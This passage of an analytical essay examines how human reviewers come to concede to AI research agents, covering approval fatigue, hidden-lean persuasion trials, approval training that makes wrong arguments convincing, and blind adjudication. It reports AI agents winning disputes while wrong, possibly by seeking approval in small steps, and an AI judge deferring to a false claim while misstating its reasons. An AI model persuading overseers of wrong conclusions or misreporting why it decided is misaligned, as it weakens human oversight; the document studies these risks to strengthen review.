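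On the other reading, these measures would look much the same if more faults were getting through. The merge rate, like W, can stay the same while the work gets worse and reviewers grow more lenient. A reversal provides independent evidence, but only after someone notices the fault. He and colleagues rule out a sudden drop in quality but not slower harms, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

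The first reading is plausible for faults that make software fail within weeks, but it offers little reassurance about faults as hard to notice as a weak control condition.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that review had also become sparser in open-source projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell by 64% for pull requests with detectable AI use and by 54% for the rest. Part of this drop could be due to wordier code, which lowers the rate even if reviewers write as many comments as before. AI-assisted pull requests were also typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but this gap vanished when Bodkin and colleagues weighted every contributor equally.

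Results from other studies of open-source projects are mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that a person wrote with AI help were closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments than those from humans but were merged faster.

None of this gives a value for c. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code and found it sound, never opened it, or had an objection and dropped it, and the approval looks the same in each case.

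### Automatic approval and interruption

People who work with coding agents can stop reviewing individual steps altogether. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. Among those with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

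Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. People who approve every step rarely need to interrupt the agent, while those who let it run interrupt when it goes wrong. That interpretation is reasonable, but people who stay for 750 sessions are probably those who trusted the tool most from the start, so the figures don't show how far any one person changed.

Interruptions are also a poor measure of objections. In about a third of them, users supplied missing context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Even a count of corrections alone would miss the errors that users noticed but let stand, which are also needed to estimate c.

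*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions and approved or rejected the agent's requests. In each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

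The decline could come from tiredness, the habit of clicking "yes", or the absence of danger in earlier requests, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic published the result to support replacing human approval with an automated check.

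Real users approve 97% of such requests, most of which are probably harmless, but they reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval. A dispute over a control condition is more like a plan than a single command, so the testers' 86% approval rate would be a poor estimate of c for research. The contrast also suggests that an agent might win more often if it asked for approval one small step at a time than if it had to defend the whole design at once.

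## Concessions won by persuasive argument

An agent that has to defend a design gives reasons for it, and sometimes the reasons win the reviewer over. In the control dispute, the agent replied with six citations and a small pilot study. A reviewer might concede after such a reply in any of three ways:

- Good reasons convince her. She looks at the pilot data, finds that the run was large enough to detect a difference of a few points, and drops her objection.
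- Bad reasons convince her. The pilot was far too small and the six papers measured something other than deception, but the reply reads well and she thinks it answers her.
- She goes along unconvinced. She still thinks the control is weak, but she approves the experiment because contesting it would take too long.

The lab records a win each time. It could find some of the unconvinced reviewers by asking them, since they know they still have doubts. Asking wouldn't identify reviewers who were persuaded by bad reasons or influenced by the halo effect.

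Good reasons sometimes support a wrong position, as when a well-run pilot misses a real effect by chance, so even a careful reviewer makes some false concessions. But good reasons are easier to find for a right position, so she concedes much more often when the agent is right (a) than when it is wrong (c). If bad reasons convince her about as easily as good ones, c rises close to a. She assessed the argument herself and got it wrong, so she isn't deferring in the narrow sense, and hiding the agent's record from her would not prevent the mistake.

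### Assigning the side at random

An agent that wins most of its disagreements may usually be right, may be good at arguing, or both. To separate the two, researchers can take a question with two possible answers and flip a coin to decide which one the agent argues for. The coin flip is unrelated to the merits, so people who judge only on the merits will side with the agent about half the time.

Let p be the share of people who choose A when the agent argues for A, and r the share who choose A when it argues for B. The effect of the argument is p − r, and with a fair coin

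share who follow the agent = ½ + ½(p − r).

If 80% follow the agent, the effect is 60 percentage points. On the simplest interpretation, 60 people in 100 would have accepted whichever answer the agent gave. The other 40 chose for themselves, and half of them happened to agree with it.

If one answer is known to be correct, the test also measures a, the rate at which people follow the agent to the right answer, and c, the rate at which they follow it to the wrong one. If both answers are defensible, the test measures only the agent's influence.

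### Fifty analysts and an agent with a hidden lean

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a trial of this kind. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions.

The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that works out causes from data. Each spent about an hour analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative with Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.8. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme helped the farms and recommend whether to roll it out or discontinue it. Along the way they made four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует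 нашими решениями* gives the share of participants who followed the agent on each decision.

| Decision | Options | Followed the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure of productivity | Yield per operating cost, or crop yield per hectare | 92% |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels, or changes over time (difference-in-differences) | 82% |
| Farms to cover | All members, or only enrolled farms | 81% |
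| Weighting | By production, or every farm equally | 90% |

In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, Cornelißen (2026) flipped a coin for each participant and each decision to choose the option the agent would favour. The agent received a hidden instruction to argue for that option, but it had to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Cornelißen reports that no participant suspected that the agent's views came from an instruction.

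Participants followed the lean 86% of the time on average. That is an effect of 72 points by the formula above, and Herdağdelen and colleagues report the same estimate (p < 0.001).

Most of these decisions were not disagreements, because in 77% of them the agent stated its side before the participant had taken one. Many participants probably had no view yet. The cases closest to a logged disagreement are those in which the participant took a side first and the agent argued for the other. Participants then switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when the agent agreed with them. The 60% probably comes from few cases. If all 50 people made all four decisions, the participant took a side first in at most about 46 of the 200, and the agent would have opposed roughly half of those.

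Even so, a lab that logged these cases would record a win rate of about 60% for an agent whose positions were chosen by coin flip.

### From the analysis to the recommendation

A fifth coin flip determined which final recommendation the agent favoured, and this had a smaller and uncertain effect. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 54% of participants recommended a rollout when the agent favoured one and 36% when it favoured the alternative. In the main analysis, which adjusts for some of the participants' characteristics, the effect was 17 percentage points (p = 0.069).

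TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* adds that the unadjusted result was significant (p = 0.037), but that both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect in only one direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double them. Each person made only one recommendation, so a rough 95% interval extends about 27 points either way. The true effect could be zero, or it could be more than 40 points.

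The lean may also have led some people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. The increase was 23 points, but this could also be due to chance (p = 0.110).

According to Obozrevatel, the researchers think the effect was smaller because participants had by this stage calculated the programme's benefit and could compare it with a set threshold, a productivity gain of 3–4%. But the agent had already influenced the choices behind that calculation. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on the four analytical decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

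A few small wins can therefore determine a result that nobody disputes. In the invented example, the choice of control determines whether the training method gets credit for 15 points or 2. Once the reviewer has conceded that choice, she has little reason to object to the paper's conclusion, and the log shows one win on a technical detail.

### Persuaded or going along

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants who conceded were convinced or just went along. On 39% of decisions, participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives, which suggests that some conceded without much thought. When asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. That looks more like conviction, but people who have to justify a choice they never thought about may just use the only argument they have heard.

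Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so forgetting does not explain the omission. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, though the agent had influenced them about as much as it influenced those who gave it more of the credit. People who had followed the agent's every lean were as confident as the rest. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A lab that interviewed reviewers to sort its log would have the same problem.

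TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's independence. This is a fair defence of the participants, since both options were defensible and good reasons could have convinced every one of them. But their choices aren't evidence for the agent's position, because most of them would have heard good reasons for the other option, and followed those, if the coin had landed the other way.

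According to Cornelißen, the researchers attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. They suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the expert's own view first. Asking first may not be enough, because participants who had already taken a side still ended up agreeing with the agent about three-quarters of the time, including those who had agreed with it from the start. But if the reviewer writes down her view first, there will at least be a record if she changes her mind.

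### Limits of the trial

The effect is probably smaller in ordinary work. The researchers had strengthened the agent's leans to measure their influence, and they used one task, one model and synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. A reviewer who has worked on deception tests for years should be harder to influence. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started, which hardly matters for an effect of 72 points but is another reason for caution about the recommendation.

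An agent without a hidden instruction can still have strong preferences. In a separate check, agents with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so ordinary users would all hear the case for the same side. If ten reviewers concede the same point to the same model, the lab has far fewer than ten independent opinions.

The trial also provides no estimate of c, because neither option was wrong. People might resist an argument with a real flaw in it, and the agent was instructed to give way when the data clearly contradicted it. TecnoAndroid describes a July 2026 study by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro that did use wrong advice. Its 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. When they saw deliberately wrong hints from an AI, far fewer admitted ignorance, accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and confidence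 nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. A reviewer has more information than these participants did, because she knows the field and can examine the data.

The agent may also have helped the analysts. Of another 11 people who chose to work without one, 6 made serious methodological errors, compared with 3 of the 50 who used it. Those 11 also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. Mediafax notes that the two groups are not comparable, since those who worked without the agent had less experience on average. If the agent did cause part of the difference, it both prevents outright mistakes and determines the choices that have no right answer. It would then deserve many of its wins on technical points, and the reputation it earned from them could help it win on questions of judgement.

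A test that assigns sides at random may weaken an agent's arguments and so underestimate how persuasive the agent is when it defends its own position. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured language models' views on subjective questions and then had the models debate those questions. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. The paper takes its findings as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that sincerely holds a mistaken position isn't lying and would argue for it with the same advantage.

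### Persuasion on public questions

The trial had no human advocate for comparison. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. The human persuaders included laypeople, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters.

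The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, did research in advance, practised live for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a UK fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI limited to human response speed and message length.

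How much these results apply to research disputes depends on what the reviewer can check. Members of the public in a text conversation usually have no data of their own, and nobody expects them to test what they hear, but a reviewer can open the pilot data or run the disputed control. She also starts with a specific objection, so a long reply that never addresses it shouldn't persuade her. When an experiment can settle the question, these results are probably a poor guide to how often she will concede.

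The advantage of quantity will probably carry over, though, because a research agent can produce citations, pilot studies and rebuttals faster than anyone can examine them. Suppose the agent's reply contains one false claim and the reviewer has time to check three claims, chosen at random. She has a 75% chance of checking the false one if the reply makes four claims, but only a 25% chance if it makes twelve. The longer reply looks better supported and is harder to refute. Limiting the length of replies would remove some of this advantage, much as it did in the experiment.

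Disputes about interpretation are closer to public questions. A reviewer can't quickly check whether a test captures the kind of deception that matters, so she has to weigh arguments, and the agent can supply more of them than she can. Her specialist knowledge should still protect her somewhat, but Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments don't show how much.

### Arguments that training has selected

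Bowkis and colleagues warn that training on human approval, in which developers reinforce the outputs people rate highly, tends to leave the errors that people miss. A simple calculation shows how this can happen without any intention to mislead.

Suppose an agent writes 100 arguments, 60 for right positions and 40 for wrong ones. Raters approve 54 of the 60 and 10 of the 40. The developer then trains the agent to argue only in ways that raters approved. Assume that the training works perfectly, so the agent's new arguments resemble the 64 approved ones, and that reviewers judge as the raters did.

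| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent is right (q) | 60% | 84% |
| Reviewers concede when it is right (a) | 90% | 100% |
| Reviewers concede when it is wrong (c) | 25% | 100% |
| Win rate (W) | 64% | 100% |
| False concessions per 100 disagreements | 10 | 16 |

The agent is now wrong in 16 cases instead of 40. But reviewers used to catch 30 of the 40 errors and now catch none, so 16 errors get through instead of 10.

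Real training would only partly teach an AI researcher to persuade reviewers when it is wrong, because developers also train agents on tasks with checkable answers, which directly rewards being right. A specialist reviewer may also notice faults that raters missed during training. Still, in 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training a language model for human approval made its wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators without making it better at the tasks. The risk is greatest where raters and reviewers tend to miss the same faults, which is likely if a lab uses its own researchers for both jobs.

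### Graders with their own results

Polished work doesn't always persuade people. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors then graded the results, an arrangement Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation.

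The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The original authors graded both of the agents' papers and rejected them. These rejections suggest that reviewers don't generally give way to an AI just because it has working code and a complete manuscript.

Two rejections are still little evidence about c. Graders who accepted an agent's bad work three-quarters of the time would still reject two bad papers in a row about 6% of the time. The faults may also have been easy to see, since the agents had largely failed to answer the questions. And the authors might have been biased toward rejecting the work, because they had their own approach to the problem and a different one could look wrong to them even if it was right.

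Unlike most reviewers, the authors had also worked on the same questions and had their own unpublished results to compare with the agents' claims. The analysts in Anthropic's trial were new to the subject and usually heard the agent's view before forming their own. The reviewer in the control dispute could have been in a position similar to the authors' after two days of computing. She would then have had her own measurement, a 27% deception rate after training on unrelated text, and the agent would have had to explain it.

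## Blind adjudication of disagreements

In the control dispute, the reviewer argues one side and also decides the outcome. Under blind adjudication, someone who took no part in the disagreement and doesn't know which side is the AI's decides who was right. The reviewer can still approve the experiment because she is short of time, but the lab no longer counts her approval as a win for the agent.

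### The procedure in the control dispute

1. The reviewer and the agent each file a position with its evidence. She writes that the experiment needs the control trained on unrelated text, and that the agent's pilot was too small to rule out an effect. The agent writes that the untrained model is adequate, and attaches its six papers and the pilot data.
2. A neutral party rewrites both positions in one format (claim, evidence, known weaknesses) and to one maximum length. The new versions contain no names, no mention of past disagreements and no habits of style that might give the agent away. Both sides check that the rewriting hasn't changed their meaning.
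3. The adjudicator, a researcher from another team, reads the two positions in an order that a coin flip decides. He can open the pilot data and the papers. Nobody tells him whether the reviewer conceded.
4. He gives a verdict and his confidence in it, for example 80% that the experiment needs the extra control. He may also answer that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Only then does he guess which position is the AI's.
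5. The lab logs the verdict, the confidence and the guess next to the original outcome. If someone later runs the control and measures a deception rate of 27%, the lab can score the verdict. Over many cases it can also check whether his 80% verdicts are right about 80% of the time.

The procedure deals with some causes of false concessions much better than others.

| Cause | What the procedure changes | What it leaves |
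| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's reputation | The adjudicator sees no name or record | He may recognise the agent from its arguments |
| Trust in machines | He doesn't know which answer came from a machine | The same |
| Tiredness and workload | Ruling for the agent saves him no work | The reviewer may be too busy to file a good case |
| Persuasive argument | He reads both sides at equal length and can check the data | A good argument for a wrong conclusion may still convince him |
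| Reluctance to object | Nothing | Objections that nobody raises never reach him |

Blind adjudication could help the lab distinguish the two agents that both had a 75% win rate, even though one was right in 80% of disagreements and the other in 50%. If blind adjudicators sided with an agent 85% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, the better agent would win 72% of its disagreements and the worse one 52.5%. The adjudicators' rates are invented, and the benefit depends on them. If adjudicators who saw only the worse agent's arguments wrongly sided with it as often as reviewers who also knew its record, the two agents would still look alike.

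### Blinded and unblinded assessors in clinical trials

Medical researchers have long used this kind of blinding. In many trials, an assessor judges whether a wound has healed or a patient's symptoms have eased. An assessor who knows which patients got the new treatment may see more improvement in them.

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) compared blinded and unblinded assessors' judgements of the same yes-or-no outcomes in 21 trials with 4,391 patients. Each trial's results were expressed as odds ratios, the odds of treatment failure in the experimental group divided by the odds in the control group, so a figure below 1 favours the experimental treatment. The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found a modest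 benefit, with an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded ones would typically find about 0.51.

Reclassifying a median of only 3% of a trial's patients would have removed this exaggeration. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed about a median of 78% of patients, but when they disagreed, the unblinded assessors tended to favour the new treatment. They recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the experimental groups and 18% fewer in the control groups.

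A high rate of agreement between reviewers and blind adjudicators could mislead an AI lab, because it doesn't show whether reviewers favour the agent more often than adjudicators do. Suppose the two favour the same side in 78 of 100 disagreements. If reviewers side with the agent in 11 of the remaining 22 and adjudicators do so in the other 11, the agent has the same win rate with both. If the split is 16 to 6 instead, the rate of agreement is still 78%, but the agent's win rate is 10 percentage points higher with reviewers.

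A later, larger analysis by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues covered 66 trials and 9,451 patients. It found a ratio of 0.71, which means unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment effect by about 29%.

The MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), appears to contradict these results. Moustgaard and colleagues compared trials that used blinding with different trials that did not. They found no evidence that blinding patients, healthcare providers or assessors made an average difference to the estimated effect. When they compared trials not reported as double blind with those that were, the ratio was 1.02, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.13. They suggested that blinding may matter less than is often believed, or that their method may have missed its effect because of imprecision or other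 differences between the trials. They still recommended blinding as a safeguard.

Both findings can hold because the two studies made different comparisons. When two assessors judge the same patients in the same trial, little differs apart from what they know, whereas two separate trials may differ in many other ways. Hróbjartsson, in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, points out that double-blind trials may have better methods overall and larger samples.

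This explanation has a weak point, because poor methods usually make a treatment look better and so should have widened the gap between unblinded and blinded trials. A real bias would be hidden only if some other difference between the trials worked in the opposite direction. Two guesses are that researchers leave assessors unblinded mainly when they see little room for bias, and that teams that take the trouble to blind also deliver the treatment better and get larger real effects.

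The type of outcome matters too, since an assessor's hopes can't change whether a patient has died. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a systematic review, found that blinding assessors made a negligible difference in studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes (a ratio of 1.01), but that unblinded assessors exaggerated effects on subjective outcomes. The type of outcome can't explain the MetaBLIND result for assessors, though, because that comparison was limited to subjective outcomes.

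It is also possible that the 21 trials were unusual, since researchers who pay for both kinds of assessor may do so because they expect bias. The ratios in individual trials also ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, so in some trials the unblinded assessors were much less favourable to the new treatment. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, another systematic review, rates the evidence from within trials as moderately certain and the evidence from comparing different trials as less certain. It concludes that both kinds of evidence suggest results are exaggerated when assessors are unblinded.

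The comparison within trials is more useful to an AI lab, because the lab would also have two people judge the same disagreement. The trials suggest that knowing which side is which can distort a verdict, but they give no reason to expect that the distortion would be 36%, or even that it would favour the AI.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues also left out trials in which a blinded committee only reviewed the findings of unblinded clinicians. Such committees often know what the clinician concluded, or see only the events that the clinician reported. A lab would make the same mistakes if it told the adjudicator that the reviewer had conceded, or if it sent only the disputes that reviewers appealed, because the false concessions would mostly be among the disputes that nobody appealed.

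### Revealing context in stages

Forensic examiners sometimes need information that could bias them. In 2006 Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real case years earlier. The researchers told each expert that the pair was the FBI's well-known mistaken match from the investigation of the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Four of the five changed their conclusion, three of them to "no match".

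Withholding all context would have prevented this, but an examiner may need to know what surface a print came from and must eventually see the suspect's print. In 2008 Dan Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking for DNA evidence. The analyst interprets the sample from the crime scene and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's profile. Dror and others later extended the method to fingerprints and other comparisons. Some laboratories also have a case manager who knows the whole file and passes on only what the examiner needs, much like the neutral party in the control dispute.

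An adjudicator of AI research could work in three stages and record a verdict at each. First, he sees only the two positions and the data. Then he learns about the project, for example that the lab plans to publish a 15-point drop as its main result. Finally, he learns who took which side and how often the AI agent has won before.

The lab would log the second verdict as the outcome and keep the third for comparison. Suppose that in 40 disagreements the adjudicators sided with the agent 22 times before they knew its identity and record, and 28 times afterwards. The agent's reputation would then be worth 15 percentage points with these adjudicators, a figure that the lab could get no other way from ordinary work. (Some of the six changes might be for the better, if the record was sound.)

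### Blind comparisons of AI and human work

AI work has often done well in blind comparisons with human work, so hiding an agent's reputation does not necessarily make it lose.

One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes GDPval, a test of AI on realistic professional tasks that OpenAI published in September 2025. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience, in industries from finance to law, designed tasks that would take a person four to seven hours. AI models and other experts did the tasks. A third group of experts then graded the results without knowing which were the AI's, taking about an hour per question.

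The human experts won narrowly, and the AI lost mainly because it formatted results badly or didn't follow instructions exactly, not because it made factual errors. The neutral party's rewriting would partly hide such faults, so an adjudicator of research disputes might judge the AI more favorably than these graders did. The models of 2025 were also much weaker than today's.

By October 2026, an AI was outperforming human experts by a wide margin at a task closer to a reviewer's own. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared 134 expert reviews of unpublished papers with Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of the same papers. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays its reviewers well, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality.

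Three former journal editors each judged ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews, seeing the two side by side without knowing who had written which (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). According to Times Higher Education, they preferred the AI's review in 26 of their 30 judgements (87%). GPT-5.5, a model from a different developer, judged all the pairs and preferred the AI's review overall every time.

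The editors' 30 judgements cover only ten pairs. If the three editors mostly agreed, the result is closer to nine wins in ten pairs, with the usual 95% interval running from about 56% to almost 100%. The AI's lead is still unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

Critics have found more serious problems with what the judges knew. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, passes on a concern that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that the judges didn't have the papers, so they may have preferred the AI's reviews for their form rather than their substance. (He developed this critique partly with a review he had an AI write.) King and Worthington did try to separate the two, by rewriting human reviews in the AI's style and checking the claims in both kinds of review against the manuscripts. The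 rate of incorrect claims in the AI's reviews was about a third of the rate in the human ones. Dolan adds that when the AI judge got the full manuscripts, it still preferred the AI's review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

The judges in these comparisons chose the better piece of work and didn't have to decide which of two incompatible claims was true. One review can be more useful than another and still be wrong about the point on which they conflict. But the results show that people will side with an AI when they don't know it is one. If an agent deserves its 90% win rate, blind adjudication is unlikely to lower that rate much and might even raise it, since some reviewers discount advice because it comes from a machine.

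### Recognising the AI by its style

People who work with an AI agent every day learn its habits, so as adjudicators they may recognize its side of a disagreement and no longer be blind. Rewriting the arguments removes many of these signs, but the content can still reveal which side is the AI's. For example, few people would read six papers and run a pilot study in an afternoon to defend a control condition.

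The adjudicators' guesses about which side is the agent's can be used to estimate how often they recognise it. If they can't tell the sides apart, they will guess correctly about half the time. Suppose they are right 60% of the time. If they recognise the agent in some cases and guess at random in the rest, they recognise it in 20% of cases, because 20% plus half of the other 80% makes 60%. The agent's reputation can then influence at most a fifth of the verdicts, compared with all of them in ordinary review. At 95% correct guesses, the share would be 90%, which is too high to call the adjudication blind.

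Testing whether adjudicators can tell which position is the AI's takes many cases. With 40 guesses, adjudicators who guess at random will often score anywhere from 35% to 65%. A guess may also be based on the verdict. An adjudicator who thinks that AIs are usually right will tend to attribute the stronger position to the AI, so his guess doesn't show that he favoured that position because it was the AI's.

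The rewriting can introduce errors. A neutral party who misunderstands the reviewer's point about the size of the pilot may leave it out, and the adjudicator won't know it is missing. Both sides therefore check the new versions, although a reviewer with eleven other items waiting may not check hers carefully.

### Missing context

People outside a project often fail to see why a detail matters. An adjudicator might think an extra control is excessive because he doesn't know that an earlier project had to withdraw a result that lacked one. Reviewers who worked on the project would know, which is a good reason to value their judgement.

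The complaints about the Harvard experiment show how a lab could reduce this problem. The adjudicator should work in the same field, have the data and the full experimental plan as well as the two summaries, and be able to question both sides through the neutral party. This makes the adjudicator better informed but also makes it easier to guess who is who, especially in a small lab where everyone has heard about the dispute. Outside experts would know less about the agent's habits, but also less about the project.

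Some missing context doesn't matter for the record. If the reviewer's statement left out her reason for objecting, the agent couldn't answer that reason either, and the lab should send the dispute back to both sides before anyone rules on it.

The agent's record is context too, and someone who always sides with a very reliable agent may make better decisions than a blind adjudicator. The record can reasonably influence the decision about the experiment, but it should not influence the verdict in the log, which has to be new evidence. Under staged disclosure, the adjudicator logs a blind verdict before anyone consults the record, which can then inform the decision.

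### Arguments that persuade a blind adjudicator

Blinding removes the effect of a name, as the anonymous copies did in the finance experiment, but it doesn't keep reviewers from being persuaded by a good argument for a wrong conclusion. The data analysts in Anthropic's trial mostly followed an agent even though it had no famous name.

Adjudication should still help a little, because those analysts mostly heard the case for one option, while an adjudicator reads a case for each. The length limit also stops the agent from winning just by writing more. But an agent with unlimited patience may use its 500 words better than a hurried reviewer uses hers, in which case the verdict depends partly on who argues better. The reviewer could have a second AI help her write her statement, which would make the two statements closer in quality, but the helper might also persuade her to drop a sound objection.

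Checking the evidence protects an adjudicator better than reading about it. In the control dispute, he could look at the pilot data and calculate that a run of that size would miss a drop of a few points more often than not. He has less to check on questions of interpretation, so a blind verdict there is only one more person's opinion, although the agent's reputation didn't shape it.

### An hour for each dispute

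GDPval's graders took an hour per judgement. At that pace, a reviewer who disagrees with an agent forty times a day would need five full-time adjudicators, not counting the time spent rewriting the arguments to hide who made them, and no lab will pay for that. The graders were judging work that had taken hours to do, so a narrow dispute over one control may take less time, but a dispute over what a result means could take more.

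The lab doesn't have to adjudicate every disagreement to measure how reliable the agent is. It can let reviewers decide as usual, so that work isn't delayed, and later send a random sample of disagreements to adjudicators. Judging 50 cases a quarter would take about 50 hours. If the agent won 75% of them, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, and 200 cases would reduce it to about 6. The sample has to come from all disagreements, including those that reviewers conceded without arguing.

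A late verdict can't fix the disputed experiment. Waiting for the adjudicator would be worthwhile for a few decisions, such as widening the agent's permissions or publishing a safety result.

### An AI as the adjudicator

An AI adjudicator would remove most of the cost and might also be good at finding mistakes. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports on a preprint that repeated a 2008 experiment in which 607 human reviewers read clinical trial reports containing deliberate errors. The human reviewers had found 27% of the errors. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, and the weakest of the 15 language models tested found more than half. The models averaged between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per manuscript.

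The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people. Nobody had asked them to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found one bad enough to reject the paper. The errors were also well-known methodological faults, such as flawed randomisation, which models can learn to look for. Disputes between a reviewer and an agent tend to be about something less standard.

A greater worry is that the adjudicator may share the agent's mistakes. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers based on GPT and Claude models score papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. This doesn't prove that the AI reviewers shared mistakes, since human scores are noisy and two good judges should agree. But their scores also rose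 by 0.45 points on average after a language model rewrote a paper to raise its score without changing the science, so both AI reviewers evidently gave some weight to style.

Mistakes that an AI adjudicator shares with the agent could inflate the agent's win rate. Take the agent that is right in half of its disagreements, and an adjudicator that sides with it 90% of the time when it is right. If the adjudicator's errors were independent of the agent's, it might side with the agent 20% of the time when the agent is wrong, for a win rate of 55%. Now suppose that in half of the cases where the agent is wrong, the adjudicator shares the agent's mistake and sides with it. The adjudicator then sides with a wrong agent 60% of the time (all of one half and 20% of the other), and the win rate rises to 75%. This matches the agent's inflated win rate with its human reviewers, even though the adjudicator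 did not know which side was the agent's.

A model from another developer should share fewer mistakes with the agent, but the correlation of 0.49 was between models from different developers.

AI adjudicators may need blinding as much as people do. In the August 2026 audit of medical imaging agents by Roy and colleagues, four Claude models answered yes-or-no questions about radiology images and then received a false finding that contradicted their answers. The finding came either from an image analysis tool the model had called or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. Claude Opus 5 gave up a correct answer in 1 of 13 cases when the finding came from the tool and in 10 of 13 when it was attributed to a radiologist. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave up most of its correct answers either way.

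The model may have been responding to how the findings arrived rather than to the label "radiologist". The tool's finding arrived as structured data that the model had requested, while the radiologist's arrived as ordinary text that it hadn't. Roy and colleagues say that their design can't separate these explanations. The audit was also a pilot with 20 questions. Under either explanation, a lab can take the same precaution of giving an AI adjudicator both positions in identical form and without sources. Otherwise the adjudicator may defer to the human side, which would make the agent's record too low.

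When the models switched to the wrong answer, they almost never mentioned a conflict and usually cited the image as their reason. For example, Opus 5 first described a patient's diaphragm as having its normal curve, but after the radiologist's false claim, it described the curve as lost. A lab that read only the final explanation would think the model had reached its own conclusion from the image, so the lab can't rely on an AI adjudicator's stated reasons to find out whether the adjudicator deferred.

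Some precautions take little effort when the judge is an AI. In the Harvard experiment, the AI judge compared every pair of reviews in both orders, and a review counted as the winner only if it won both times. A lab could do the same, use models from two developers and treat split verdicts as unresolved until a person has looked at them. It would still need people to adjudicate a random sample of the cases on which the models agree, because any mistakes both models share with the agent will be among those cases.

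## Estimating false concessions and correcting the record

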